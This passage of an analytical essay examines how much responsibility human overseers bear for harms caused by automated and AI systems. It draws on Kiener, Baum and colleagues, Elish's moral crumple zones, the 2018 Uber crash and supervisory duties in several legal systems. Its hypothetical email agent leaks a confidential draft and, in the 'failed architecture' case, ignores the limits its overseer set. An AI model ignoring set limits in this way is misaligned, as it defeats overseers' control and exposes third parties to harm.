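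An account in this sense includes a justification of one's conduct as well as information about causes. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, contrasts a person who must answer for a harm with an eyewitness, who only reports it. A nurse who saw the collision may describe it better than anyone, but she has nothing to justify. If the technician owes an account, she is what philosophers call answerable, and she has to say what she was doing and why she thought it was enough.

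| Situation | Broken duty? | Blame? | Account? | Compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cart hits a visitor too fast for an attentive technician, who owed only care, to stop it | No | No | Disputed | No |
| The technician files an incident report after a fixed deadline because she was giving the visitor first aid | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the delay caused a loss |
| The technician watches films all shift, but no cart goes wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the hospital | No |
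| The hospital's insurer receives the visitor's valid claim | No | No | No | Yes |

The dispute in the top row matters most for overseers, since a good overseer will usually be in that position after an accident.

### The secretary agent

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that such an overseer does owe an account. They discuss AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without asking permission for each. In their main example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her professional correspondence. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, arranging or declining meetings and passing on whatever needs her attention.

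Suppose an AI answers 40 messages an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour day. If the person overseeing it spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would lose two hours and forty minutes a day, and might as well answer many of them herself. If she reviewed only overall patterns afterwards, she would save that time but might find a problem only after it had caused harm.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent do most of her work before it acts. She writes down the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent has acted within these limits, she inspects what it did and revises them. In one of their illustrations, the agent declines a week's worth of meetings, each for a sensible reason, but it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask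 at short notice. She had never written down that supervision matters more than a journalist's call, and she may not have realized she thought so until she saw the pattern.

They then argue that this work is how she performs her duty, not just evidence that she took it seriously. A role brings a duty to guard against certain harms, as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against injuries during an operation. The limits she sets specify what her role requires her to protect. Once she has delegated the work to an agent, they say, guarding against those harms consists of setting, monitoring and refining its limits, and there is nothing further for her to do in that role. In civil-law terms, she has an obligation of means, because she can perform it fully even if a confidential manuscript still reaches the wrong reader.

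The claim that there is nothing further to do needs qualifying. If she happens to see the agent attaching a confidential draft to an email, she should stop it, even if none of her limits required an alert. Baum and colleagues can probably accept this, since they treat live intervention as a complement to limits set in advance.

An employee is harder to fit into Baum and colleagues' account. They make the decision to deploy part of the overseer's duty, so she must not use a system until she can genuinely oversee it. The research head can switch off her agent, but the hospital technician did not choose the carts and cannot send them back. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's rules may restrict what an overseer can write into the limits. They also leave aside delegation by institutions, which would include the hospital. The technician therefore has only part of the duty they describe,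 and the rest presumably belongs to whoever bought the carts and set their speed.

### Reasonable limits, negligent limits and failed architecture

Suppose the research head forbids the agent to send confidential work outside the group and reads its logs every week, but an exchange unlike anything in those logs leads it to expose a collaborator's draft. She set reasonable limits and checked the logs conscientiously, so she broke no duty and deserves no blame. Baum and colleagues still hold that the collaborator may demand that she account for the harm, and that she must do so. They call this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it does not depend on fault.

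The overseer may justify what happened, or concede that the limits had a gap but offer an excuse, such as ignorance nobody could have expected her to overcome. She may also reply that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is available, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. The collaborator's claim stands even if the overseer cannot reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

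If she had forgotten to mention unpublished work in the limits, or had stopped reading the logs after a month, that would be ordinary negligence. She would still owe an explanation, but she would have no good one, and the collaborator could blame her.

In cases of failed architecture, the overseer sets sensible limits and inspects the results, but the system does not work as it should. The software may fail to turn her limits into a form the agent can use, or the agent may ignore them while running. Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable for these failures. The overseer and the provider can both be answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues think each then answers for all of it, because adding a responsible party does not reduce anyone else's responsibility, but they leave open who should pay.

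The collaborator cannot tell these cases apart, because he can see only that his draft has leaked. This seems the best practical reason to require an account from overseers even when they were not at fault. If only careless overseers owed one, he would have to prove carelessness before he could ask for the information he needs to prove it.

### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that people are answerable for harms of this kind. He and Kiener disagree about a famous example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a blameless lorry driver hits and kills a child. Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement. As Kiener reports the test, either she still endorses her reason for acting as she did, or it makes sense for her to review how she decided and change something to prevent a repeat. The lorry driver endorses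 no reason for hitting children and has nothing to change. The same is true of the research head if her limits were faultless.

Shoemaker adds that a person is answerable for an action only if, when she acted, she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity.

Kiener accepts that the research head needs an opportunity to protect confidential work but denies that it must come at the moment of the harm, and Baum and colleagues adopt this reply. The lorry driver had no chance of avoiding the child. Earlier, though, he could check his brakes and decide how fast to drive, and the reasons for doing so were the same as the reasons against running people over. Likewise, the research head had an opportunity to protect confidential work every time she wrote or revised the limits.

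This reply deals with the point about opportunity better than with the point about judgement. Shoemaker could agree that the earlier opportunity makes her answerable for her precautions and still deny that she is answerable for the leak. The reply also depends on how broadly we describe the harm. She could certainly take precautions against "a leak of confidential work", but perhaps not against "a leak through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before". Kiener needs the broader description, which is more natural for a role, but someone still has to decide how broad it can be.

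Kiener has a separate and stronger argument for his conclusion. If the lorry driver shrugged and said the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most people would find this callous. To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from John Gardner, who thought that when someone fails to act on a reason, it persists as a reason to do the next-best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver cannot undo the death, so the next-best thing includes answering the parents' questions. Kiener thinks they may ask even if they already know he took every care, because they may need to hear it from him.

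Kiener presents this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. David Enoch, another philosopher, holds instead that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but ought to take responsibility. That would also explain why shrugging is callous. The disagreement makes fairly little practical difference to an overseer, since on either view she should not walk away from the visitor.

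Another difficulty is particular to overseers. Kiener's condition is that a person caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. The research head meets it because she set the agent to work. The technician only failed to stop a cart that she had not set moving, and Kiener avoids the question of whether omissions count as causes. If nobody could have stopped the cart in time, it is doubtful that she contributed to the collision at all. He seems willing to include people whose job is to stay alert, but then whether they must answer for a harm depends mostly on their duty to guard against it and very little on whether they contributed to it.

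### Whether strict answerability is an obligation of result

Strict answerability resembles an obligation of result, because harm can trigger either one however careful the person was. But someone who fails to achieve a result she owed has broken her duty unless she has an excuse, whereas Kiener insists that the lorry driver did everything his duty required. The driver still owes the parents an explanation, which he can give well by showing that he took care. Someone who fails to achieve a result she owed usually owes compensation, and proof of care may not spare her. Kiener also distinguishes strict answerability from strict liability in law, such as a producer's liability for a defective product, because due diligence can still protect an answerable person from blame or legal redress.

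Answerability is closer to the attenuated obligation of result, which leaves the debtor to disprove fault. Baum and colleagues say that an answerable overseer escapes blame if she can justify or excuse what happened, but may be blamed if she can do neither. So she has to produce the defence. This is reasonable in a conversation between the research head and her collaborator, because she has the logs and he does not. It would be more serious in a disciplinary hearing or a court. If the hospital treated the technician's inability to explain the cart's left turn as evidence of carelessness, it would turn her duty to explain into a duty to prove her innocence. To avoid this, whoever judges her has to separate what she can be expected to know, which is mostly her own conduct, from how the system works.

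The duty to give the account could itself be an obligation of result. The visitor either received an account or did not, and giving an honest account of her own conduct is mostly within the technician's power, while preventing every collision is not.

### Honoré on good and bad luck

Having to face an injured visitor is still a burden that a careful technician did nothing to deserve. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré offered a reason why it might be fair, in essays collected in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999). He compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their actions turn out well, even if they were partly lucky, so it is fair that they also bear the discredit when their actions turn out badly. He thought this fair only if people receive both credit and discredit, and are capable enough to earn more credit than discredit over time. Legal liability, in his view, requires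 something more, such as fault or an especially dangerous activity.

Baum and colleagues cite Honoré for the idea that accepting some luck is part of having a role. This is plausible for the research head, because the agent saves her time and her correspondents will think better of her if it handles a delicate message well.

Paying for injuries would be much harder on the technician than on the hospital. Suppose the carts save the hospital £400,000 a year in porters' wages and cause £60,000 worth of injuries. If the hospital pays for the injuries, it is still £340,000 ahead. If the technician pays out of a salary of £30,000, she owes twice what she earns, and she would have earned nothing extra in a year without collisions.

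Her wage pays for her work, so even if she has a job only because of the carts, that doesn't justify making her pay for the harm they cause. By that reasoning, every employee would have to insure her employer. The arrangement could be fair if her wage included a premium for the risk, but the premium would have to be about £60,000 a year, and the hospital would do better to pay the visitors itself.

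However, she does benefit from another kind of good luck. If her carts happen to hit nobody, she will probably get a good appraisal, and she may get some credit for what was only luck. Honoré's argument therefore gives some support to asking her to explain what happened when a cart does hit someone, which puts her reputation at stake, but very little to asking her for money. It supports charging the hospital, which gets the savings.

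### The moral crumple zone

Kiener thinks the problem with AI is that too many people are responsible, more than that too few are. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, executives and users may all have contributed, and all had duties to guard against such a death. Making all of them answer for it is impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

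In practice, people often blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation.

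One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But the control room instruments did not directly show the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

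Elish is describing more than scapegoating. She points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Not every automated system produces this effect. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. The technicians also had no way to tell that anything was wrong except from patients' reports of pain.

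### The Uber crash in Arizona

The best-known example for AI oversight is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

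The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so it relied on the driver. The driver had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it, after the car had travelled roughly 100 yards. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

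Phone records showed that the driver's streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. It also found that she had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

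The investigators also strongly criticized Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety department, no manager dedicated to safety and no formal safety plan. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. The car also came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, assuming the sensors worked ideally.

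The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability when it names a probable cause, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

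The law treated the driver and the company differently. According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, prosecutors had declined to criminally charge Uber. One of them told the judge that the driver's only job had been to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that, with one person in the car, a crash had been bound to happen eventually.

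Some commentators treat the driver as a clear victim of the crumple zone. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on his own website, complains that the NTSB named her as the cause even though it had described the loss of vigilance as inevitable after dozens of uneventful laps. She had completed the route 73 times. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls her a "liability sponge" and argues that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

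Htin's argument is effective against a duty of result but less so against a duty of care, which already allows for reasonable lapses. Letting attention drift is also different from using a phone against company policy. Using the phone is still a fault even though it may be predictable that bored drivers will do it, just as speeding is a fault even though some drivers will predictably speed. The predictability mainly strengthens the case against Uber, which could have guarded against phone use. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

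On the NTSB's findings, the Uber driver was at fault, so her case is not an example of someone answering for harm without fault. The distribution of blame does fit Elish's description. Only the driver faced a criminal charge, but if one person's responsibility does not diminish another's, her fault did not reduce that of the managers who removed her colleague and seldom checked the cameras. Uber's settlement compensated the family, but a company can pay a settlement without explaining its conduct to anyone.

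Suppose instead that the driver had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked van 1.2 seconds before the impact. On Kiener's view, the driver would still have owed the family a short account. The managers would have owed a much longer one because they had had months to take precautions. But television stations would probably still have looped the footage of the driver's face, as they did in 2018. If strict answerability applied only to the person in the seat, it would put a careful driver in the crumple zone too.

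## How the law treats people who supervise other agents

Employers, parents, military commanders, company directors and governments all have to answer in some way for people who make their own decisions. Courts have worked on these supervisors' duties for much longer than on those of AI overseers, and the duties differ widely. French parents owe something very close to an obligation of result for their children's accidents, while the directors of a Delaware company have to do little more than try. The hospital and its technician could each resemble several of these supervisors, so the reasons for the differences matter more than the rules.

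### French employers

Since 1898, French workers who are hurt on the job have received compensation on a fixed scale without having to prove that anyone was at fault. In exchange, they cannot sue the employer for full damages. The main exception is *faute inexcusable* (inexcusable fault), which entitles them to a higher pension and further damages. From 1941 the courts reserved it for faults of exceptional gravity. The jurist F. Meyer, commenting on the Cour de cassation's decision in *Société Valeo contre Consorts X* (2002), counted fewer than 400 successful claims a year against 750,000 accidents.

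*Valeo* was one of 29 asbestos rulings that France's Cour de cassation gave on 28 February 2002. The worker had spent about eight years at a company that processed asbestos, the last of them in 1964, and fell ill with mesothelioma in 1997. The company argued that no employer could have known of the danger before 1976, and that it was unfair to demand evidence of precautions taken more than thirty years earlier. The court ruled against the company, holding that the employment contract bound the employer to an obligation of result for the worker's safety. A breach was inexcusable if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and had not taken the measures needed to protect the worker.

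Despite the name, those two conditions look a lot like ordinary negligence. But the court later applied the obligation outside accident claims, and by 2010 it was taking the word "result" literally. In one case that year, a manager psychologically abused an employee. The employer gave the manager a warning and offered the employee a transfer, then moved the manager when she declined for family reasons. The court held that the employer had breached its duty even though it had acted to stop the abuse.

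In CMS's *L'obligation de sécurité de résultat*, an early 2016 article, the employment lawyer Marie-Pierre Schramm argued that this case law discouraged the employers who were trying hardest, because a company that had done everything it could to prevent a risk lost as automatically as one that had done nothing. She also thought the rule encouraged artificial lawsuits, since a missed medical appointment could be enough for a breach.

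Schramm's argument about incentives is slightly overstated. Even under automatic liability, an employer that prevents an accident avoids paying damages, so it still has a reason to take precautions that work. But it gets no credit for precautions that fail. This matters most for harms the employer can influence only slightly, such as mental illness, and her complaint is strongest there.

The case that changed the rule also concerned mental illness. A senior Air France flight attendant had witnessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in New York. In April 2006 he had a panic attack on his way to board a flight, and he later sued the airline for failing to protect his health after the attacks. The Cour de cassation (2015) rejected this claim on 25 November 2015. It held that an employer does not breach its safety duty if it proves that it took all the measures required by articles L. 4121-1 and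 L. 4121-2 of the Labour Code, which cover prevention, information, training and the organisation of work.

The precautions that satisfied the judges were fairly modest. When the crew came back from New York, medical staff were available day and night to see them and refer them to psychiatrists if necessary. Doctors then found the man fit for work at four examinations between 2002 and 2005. He complained that nobody had followed up in the weeks after the attacks or offered him an individual debriefing, and that the company's written risk assessment did not mention post-traumatic stress. But the judges also found that his medical evidence, from 2008, had no connection with the attacks. He would probably have lost under a stricter rule too, so the case is a poor guide to how much prevention is enough.

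Labour lawyers on the trade-union side objected to reading the ruling as a retreat to an obligation of means, pointing out that the burden of proof was still on the employer. They also defended the old rule, arguing that the employer is the one who can deliver safety because it chooses the staff, the hours and the equipment, while the employee has little say. Some added that the required "result" had always been adequate preventive measures, not the absence of illness, so careful employers had always received credit for them. This is a good answer to Schramm in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2010 case.

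The union side was right about the label, because the employer's duty is an attenuated obligation of result on Colson's scale. The court confirmed the approach in April 2019, in a case about workers' anxiety after asbestos exposure. According to the text published by the trade union confederation CFDT (2019), the appeal judges had treated exposure as proof of a breach and refused to consider the company's precautions. The full court overturned their decision and, in the legal publisher Dalloz's (2019) summary, held that exposure alone does not establish that the employer failed in its duty.

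The burden of proof is different when a worker claims inexcusable fault after an accident. According to Travail & sécurité's *La faute inexcusable de l’employeur en santé et sécurité au travail* (2026), the worker must prove both that the employer should have known of the danger and that it failed to act. One employer was not liable when a worker slipped on ice in the car park, and another was not liable when a metal door that had never malfunctioned caused an accident. But a hospital was held liable when a patient attacked an emergency doctor, because violence had been rising and its security was inadequate.

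The worker does not have to prove this in two situations. The first is when temporary staff did not receive the extra safety training that a dangerous job requires. The second is when the worker or a staff representative had already reported the risk that later caused the injury. If the hospital technician warned her manager that a cart kept taking corners too tightly, and it then broke her wrist, she would not have to prove what the hospital should have known. The rule does not help an injured visitor, but it gives the hospital a strong reason to read her reports.

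A strict duty on an employer can also make life harder for its staff. Before the Air France case, one labour lawyer predicted that employers would respond by screening recruits for stress resistance and disciplining people faster. In 2012 the court ruled on a tram driver who had gone the wrong way along the tracks. It let the operator withdraw his authorisation to drive without the safeguards that apply to disciplinary sanctions, reasoning that passengers' safety was at stake. Technicians might reasonably fear the same treatment if their hospital had to guarantee that no cart ever hit anyone.

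### Parents in France and Germany

In May 1989 a twelve-year-old boy, Sébastien Bertrand, rode his bicycle onto a main road in front of a motorcyclist, who was injured. His father argued that he should escape liability if he could show that he had raised and supervised the boy properly, which had long been the orthodox view. In *Bertrand v. Domingues* (1997), the Cour de cassation rejected that view and held that only force majeure or the victim's own fault could excuse the father, however well he had supervised his son.

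Later decisions held parents liable even for what a child did at school or in a care centre, where the parents could not have been watching. The Cour de cassation (2002), sitting as a full court, then held that the child did not have to be at fault, as long as the child's act directly caused the damage. French parents therefore owe an obligation of result, or a liability that works like one.

The law professor Patrice Jourdain (1997), in *Responsabilité du fait des mineurs*, welcomed *Bertrand*. Children are boisterous and inexperienced, so some accidents are statistically inevitable. He thought parents should bear the cost rather than victims, because parents have authority over their children and more and more families had liability insurance. He also thought the old defence had become a fiction, because it was nearly impossible to prove a good upbringing and some courts had started to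 treat the child's bad behaviour as proof of a bad upbringing.

Jourdain notes that the appeal court held Sébastien's father liable but did not make his insurer pay, so the insurance argument did not fit his case. Jourdain wanted Parliament to make such insurance compulsory, which would have solved this problem. He was also uneasy that a victim could recover damages from parents for a child's blameless act when an adult who did the same thing would owe nothing, a consequence the 2002 ruling confirmed.

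German law gives parents the defence that Sébastien's father wanted. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, anyone with a legal duty to supervise a minor is liable for damage the minor unlawfully causes, unless they prove that they supervised adequately or that the damage would have happened anyway. This is an attenuated obligation of result, like the French employer's. The same rule covers people who take over supervision by contract, such as childminders.

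The amount of supervision required depends on the child. In its *Morpheus* judgment of 2012, the Federal Court of Justice considered a thirteen-year-old who had made more than a thousand music files available on a file-sharing network, although his parents had told him not to. The court held that telling him was generally enough for a normally developed child of his age who obeyed basic instructions. Parents did not have to inspect his computer or block his access unless they had specific reasons to suspect him. The same court has expected an adult to check on a five-year-old at a playground every 15 to 30 minutes.

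The German rule is fairer to careful parents, but it can leave victims without compensation. Under that rule, if Sébastien's father had taught him to look before joining a main road and had seen him do it reliably, the injured motorcyclist might have had a claim only against Sébastien, who was twelve. German law allows such claims, but few children that age can pay them.

France has since confirmed its choice in a June 2025 law on young offenders. Parliament revised the article on parental liability, and the text adopted by the Assemblée nationale inserted *de plein droit* (automatically, without proof of fault) into the Civil Code. The same law changed the insurance rules. According to Scattolin (2025), in *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*, it provides for a parent to contribute to the victim's compensation after a conviction under article 227-17 of the Criminal Code, which punishes serious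 neglect of parental duties. A parent's fault therefore doesn't affect whether the victim receives compensation, but serious fault can affect how much the parent personally pays.

### Military commanders

A military commander's duty is less strict than that of a parent whose child is riding a bicycle, even though soldiers can do far more harm. The commander has an obligation of means under article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. He is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he failed to control them properly, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his power to prevent or punish the crimes or refer them to the authorities. The prosecution must prove all this beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof.

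The leading case concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led a rebel army. In 2002 he sent about 1,500 of his troops into the Central African Republic to support its president, and they murdered, raped and looted. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo. He set up an inquiry, had a few soldiers tried for looting, warned his troops in a speech and wrote to international bodies. The trial judges considered these measures inadequate and partly intended to protect his reputation. They convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years.

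In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that article 28 does not create strict liability or oblige a commander to take every conceivable measure. A court has to consider what was feasible at the time, and cannot simply list the crimes and the things the commander might have done, then conclude that he acted unreasonably. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes committed in another country, where he depended on the local authorities. The dissenting judges replied that he had been in regular contact with his troops and had real power over them.

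The majority's warning about lists is sensible for any duty of means, since anyone can think of another precaution after an accident. But its treatment of distance is less convincing. Bemba chose to send his troops abroad and stay behind. If distance lowers the standard, a commander can reduce his own duty by choosing to be far away, much as the technician could by switching off her alerts. It would be better to ask whether he made proper arrangements for discipline before the troops left.

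Distance did not protect General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops committed mass atrocities in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from his men, but an American military commission sentenced him to death, and the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the Americans had destroyed Yamashita's ability to control his troops and then condemned him for losing control. Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission held him strictly liable, but article 28 of the Rome Statute rules out strict liability because it requires only measures within the commander's power.

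More than 5,000 victims had taken part in Bemba's trial, and his acquittal ended any prospect of their receiving reparations from him.

### Company directors

In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors' duty to oversee the company comes from a 1996 decision by the state's Court of Chancery. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to notice. In *In re Caremark*, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try to make sure the company has a reasonable system for reporting such problems to them. But they would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. He described the claim as possibly the hardest in company law to win.

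In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable for failed oversight only if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Both amount to bad faith. The bank in that case had paid $50 million because its staff did not report suspicious transactions. Its directors were not liable, because a reporting system existed and they had not knowingly disregarded it.

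A director can therefore be very careless without breaching this duty, which is less demanding than even the lightened obligation of means on Colson's scale. Judges justify this leniency mainly by the danger of hindsight and the difficulty of finding good directors if one employee's crime could ruin them. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies do.

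Directors who make no effort to oversee their company can still be liable. Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed and explained that directors must make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try". Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so management's routine compliance with regulations was not enough. Similar claims over the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft survived a motion to dismiss in 2021, and the directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The Court of Chancery has also applied the duty to officers below the board, starting with the head of human resources at McDonald's in 2023.

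Any money from a *Caremark* claim goes to the company, not to the people who ate the ice cream, because the directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. Victims sue the company itself, under much stricter rules. The directors' duty can be so light partly because the company is already answerable to the victims.

### States and their emitters

Governments supervise factories, airlines and power stations that they mostly do not own. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about the greenhouse gases from such sources. The court classed most climate duties as obligations of conduct, which is the term international lawyers use for obligations of means. A state must use its best efforts to limit emissions, but it does not guarantee a particular temperature.

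Under the Paris Agreement, each state draws up a national plan for cutting emissions. Foster (2025) explains in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the duty to prepare, communicate and maintain this plan is an obligation of result. A state has either submitted a plan or not. The plan's contents and the steps the state takes to carry it out are matters of conduct. Similarly, the overseer in Baum and colleagues' example can be certain of setting limits for an agent but not of what the agent will do within them.

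The judges called the standard of effort "stringent" because the threat is so serious. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), by Christina Voigt, a law professor who was counsel for a conservation organisation in the proceedings, stresses that this is an objective standard. A state cannot satisfy it merely by deciding for itself that it has done enough. Several factors determine what it has to do:

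- It must have laws and administrative procedures that regulate private emitters, and it must enforce them.
- It must actively seek out scientific information, and new knowledge can raise the standard.
- International rules and technical standards count, including some that are not binding.
- A state with more money and expertise has to do more, and its duty grows as it develops.
- Likelier and graver harm calls for greater care, and scientific uncertainty is no reason to ignore a plausible risk.
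- It must assess the effects of significant projects beforehand, and notify and consult other states where necessary.

This is a reinforced obligation of means on Colson's scale. The judges said that neither kind of obligation is inherently more onerous than the other. As the list shows, a duty to do everything reasonably possible about a huge problem can be far more demanding than a duty to deliver a simple result.

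They also explained that a state can breach its duty when a private company emits the gas, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the company's conduct is not treated as the state's. The breach is therefore a failure to supervise, whereas *Bertrand* made supervision irrelevant.

It is less clear who has to prove the failure. The court suggested that a state that has not joined the climate treaties and does not cooperate with their members would bear the full burden of showing that its policies comply with international law. Foster wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual burden of proof. If it does, such a state would be in a position closer to the French employer's.

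The opinion is not binding, and it is too early to say what it will change. Foster notes that 2024 was the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and that states plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as is consistent with the 1.5°C goal. Voigt reads the opinion as preventing states from using their discretion as an excuse. That may be right about the legal standard, but a stringent standard achieves little until a court with power over the state applies it to a particular policy.

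### What moves a duty up or down the scale

| Supervisor | Kind of duty | Who has to prove what | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| French parent | Result | The parent must prove force majeure or the victim's fault | Damages, which insurance often covers |
| German parent | Attenuated result | The parent must prove adequate supervision or that it would have made no difference | Damages, which insurance often covers |
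| French employer sued for breach of its safety duty | Attenuated result | The employer must prove its preventive measures | Damages |
| French employer accused of inexcusable fault | Means, with two exceptions | The worker must prove that the employer should have known and did not act | A higher pension and further damages, which the employer can insure |
| State under the climate opinion | Reinforced means | Normally the complaining state must prove a lack of diligence | Reparation, if causation can be shown |
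| Military commander | Means | The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |
| Delaware director | Less than the lightest duty of means | Shareholders must prove bad faith | Damages owed to the company, which insurance often covers |

Control only partly explains this ranking. A parent owes a stricter duty than a commander, even though a commander can have a soldier arrested and a parent has little power over a twelve-year-old out on his bicycle. Control does help determine who has a duty at all. It also affects how much a duty of means requires, as it did for Bemba and does for poorer states.

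One reason to make employers pay for harm their workers cause to others is that employers profit from the work. Jourdain acknowledges that this reason does not apply to parents, who earn nothing from their children's activities. Since parents also have a strict duty, profit cannot be necessary for such a duty, although it makes the duty easier to justify.

The kind of sanction seems to matter more. If 10,000 families together have 20 accidents a year, at a cost of €15,000 per accident, each family can cover its share for €30 a year. A prison sentence can't be shared this way, and it would be unjust to imprison a commander who had done all he could. This is probably why the worst harms in the table go with a duty of means. The severity of a punishment is a reason to require fault, although a careful person must still make more effort when the harm is graver, as states must.

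Directors owe very little even though they are often insured, but their company is already liable to the victims and can pay. French law on workplace accidents also places the heavier liability on the organisation. According to Travail & sécurité, the employer remains civilly liable for the inexcusable fault of a foreman or site manager who directs the work on its behalf.

Who must prove care depends partly on who can get the evidence. A worker can hardly know what risk assessments the company made, and a motorcyclist cannot find out how a stranger raised his son. Courts and legislatures have therefore made the employer, and in Germany the parent, prove that they took care, while French judges stopped considering upbringing at all. After an accident with a hospital cart, the hospital has the maintenance records, the staffing plans and the contract with the provider. The technician has very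 little of this and may need the hospital's records to defend herself.

On these criteria, the hospital has most of the features that led courts to impose stricter duties. It directs the work, saves money by using the carts, can buy insurance and holds the evidence. The technician has only partial control and none of the other features. The German rule on contractual supervisors is the best precedent for giving her a heavier burden, because a childminder is also an individual paid to supervise on someone else's behalf. The comparison is limited, however, because a childminder can usually decide how many children to accept.

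### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Several writers have tried to fit AI into one of these relationships. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior argues that people who use AI systems should be strictly liable for them, as employers are for their employees. An expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed a narrower rule in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). Under this rule, an organisation that uses an autonomous system in place of a human assistant would be as liable for the system as it would be for the assistant.

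An employer is usually liable to outsiders only if the employee did something wrong. An AI system has no legal duties to breach, so someone has to decide what counts as its misconduct. The expert group suggested comparing the system with a human assistant until such systems outperform people, and after that with other available systems. This test would work for a cart that runs into a visitor, but it is harder to apply to mistakes that no human porter would make.

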